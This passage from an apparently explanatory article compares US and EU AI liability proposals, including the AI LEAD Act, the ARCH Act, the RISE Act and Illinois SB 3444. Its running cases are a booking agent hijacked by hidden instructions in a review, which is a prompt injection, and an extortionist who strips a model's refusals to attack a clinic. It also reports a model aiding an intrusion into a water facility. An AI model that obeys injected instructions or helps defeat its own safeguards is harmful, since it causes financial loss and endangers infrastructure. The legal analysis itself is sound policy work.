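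To get around this, the customers could argue that the travel company is the booking agent's developer, since the bill defines an AI system so broadly that the agent probably is one. They could also sue for negligence under state law. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

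In the unleashing case, the extortionist intentionally misused the model, so he would be liable as if he had developed it. The original developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", which must be a change the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. Removing refusals is foreseeable, and many licences allow modification, so this defence would usually fail. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, also excludes foreseeable changes from the definition of a substantial alteration in its separate model bill on product liability.

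Losing that defence wouldn't by itself make the developer liable, because the claimant would still have to prove a defect and would have no obvious safer design to point to.

The clinic may not be able to bring the claim. The bill lets individuals, classes of individuals, and the federal and state attorneys general sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", which suggests the sponsors meant to protect companies too. But its definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, and in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) the Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The clinic would probably have to rely on state law or persuade an attorney general to act.

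If the clinic could sue, an ambiguous clause might be worth almost $9 million to it. Under the clause, a developer and deployer who both contributed to the harm may each be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that they caused. But joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole loss. With the shares assumed earlier, 90% for the extortionist and 10% for the developer, the developer would owe $9,950,000 if the clause carries that normal meaning and $1,000,000 if it covers only the developer's portion.

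The treatment of contracts is clearer. Developers could no longer unreasonably limit their liability in contracts with deployers. The travel company could then argue that a $60,000 cap shouldn't apply to the developer's $400,000 share of the customers' loss. If that argument succeeded, the company would save $340,000.

Durbin argues that the bill, by letting victims sue, will make companies develop AI with safety in mind (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The Senate Judiciary Committee adds that the bill doesn't prescribe how developers should build their systems. In that respect, it fits quite well with the administration's preference for lawsuits over rules. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back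 American AI and the economy.

A more specific objection is that the bill would cover any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes this as potentially unfair to defendants. Congress can usually apply a civil law to the past if it says so plainly, so the objection probably wouldn't defeat the bill in court, though liability for past releases can't make those releases any safer.

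### Strict liability for ordinary harms or only for catastrophes

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act in early October 2026. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

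If the final text covers hijacked agents, the travel company's customers could collect their $1,000,000 from the developer without showing that the developer was careless. They might then have no need to sue the travel company, which could keep running a badly designed agent at the developer's expense unless the developer had a right to contribution from the company. In the unleashing case, the developer might owe the clinic whatever the extortionist can't pay, unless the final bill excuses developers for models that somebody else has altered.

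The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that the institute published in July for state legislatures to adopt. It would declare the development of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous and make their developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. The harm must meet at least one of these thresholds:

- 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
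- property damage above $1 billion within 12 months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything whose failure would be similarly debilitating for the state.

Neither running case comes close to the damage threshold. Even if one hidden instruction hijacked agents at 1,001 travel companies and each company lost $1,000,000, for a total of just over $1 billion, the developer could argue that stolen money isn't damage to property.

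The infrastructure category doesn't require a minimum loss, so it could apply to smaller attacks. 葉 reports that Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described to the Senate hearing a model that guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its credentials. If an attack like that cut off a city's water, the developer could be strictly liable. One clinic probably isn't important enough to qualify, though a large hospital network might be.

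Under the ARCH Act, the developer of an open-weight model could not avoid liability by arguing that someone else had tampered with it. The developer would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or a model derived from it, caused within five years of release. However, the bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, so an open-weight model can be quite powerful without being covered. Someone who cheaply strips a model's refusals would also be exempt from the Act, though still liable under other laws.

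*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. The bill would therefore cancel any contract that makes another company cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act.

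The argument about evidence is persuasive, but it applies equally to the clinic, which would have to prove its case in the ordinary way because it lost only $10 million. Because the threshold is so high, the Act would also apply mainly when the damage might exceed what a developer can pay. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so some would have too little reason to prevent the largest losses.

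### Shields for developers

Other proposals would protect developers from some claims. The RISE Act, which Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from civil claims over an AI system's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model's design, testing and known weaknesses, and they would still be liable for recklessness.

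Supporters can reasonably argue that a doctor is trained to check a suggested dose and carries insurance against mistakes. That argument doesn't apply to the travel company, which isn't using AI to practise such a profession, or to the clinic, where nobody chose or checked the agent that attacked it.

Illinois SB 3444 covers much larger harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit lawsuits over such harms against developers that did not act intentionally or recklessly and that published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill while it was before the legislature in April 2026.

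The Illinois thresholds are almost the same as those in the ARCH Act, but the consequences are nearly opposite. If a developer's ordinary carelessness contributed to $2 billion of property damage, the developer would be liable for all of it under the ARCH Act but could owe nothing under SB 3444 if it had published its reports.

Publishing a plan is also weak evidence of safety. The Illinois General Assembly's bill would require a developer to describe its risk thresholds, its precautions, and "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, but a developer could apparently meet that last requirement by stating that it won't use any.

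The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company when someone else uses its system in a way the Act prohibits. But only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so this protection doesn't affect ordinary claims by victims such as the clinic.

### Competition with China

At the Senate hearing, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst argued that the United States must not fall behind China in AI. This is a weaker argument against liability than it first appears, because a Chinese company that sold AI to Americans would face the same claims. The AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits.

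The argument is stronger for open-weight models. A foreign developer with no American assets can publish weights and ignore any judgment against it. If the extortionist had used such a model, the clinic would collect only his $50,000, whatever the statute said. An American company that published a similar model might owe millions. Strict liability could therefore discourage American releases without reducing foreign ones.

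The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this problem, since the deployer may be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A travel company that built its agent on such a developer's model would bear the whole risk, which gives it a reason to choose a developer that a court can reach. The ARCH Act has no equivalent because it exempts deployers. Neither bill would affect which model the extortionist chooses.

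葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defence and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect. None of the liability proposals would ban open-weight models, but a company that earns little from a release might decide against it if it faced five years of strict liability.

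### The directive that the European Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the revised Product Liability Directive. It would have kept each country's negligence rules but made them easier for victims to use. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had failed to take proper care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure led to what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

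The revised Product Liability Directive excludes the travel customers' financial loss, and it excludes the clinic's claim because the clinic is a company. The withdrawn directive would have covered any loss that national negligence law recognised, including a company's. Even if the customers proved that the developer never tested its model against hidden instructions, they would find it hard to show that testing would have stopped this agent from obeying the ones in this review. The withdrawn directive's presumption of causation was meant for problems of that kind. Its disclosure rule would have helped less, because neither agent is a high-risk system.

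Some campaigners wanted the directive to go further. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) called for strict liability for general-purpose AI and for coverage of open-source systems, whether or not they were commercial. Instead, a European victim whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive has to rely mainly on whichever country's negligence law applies.
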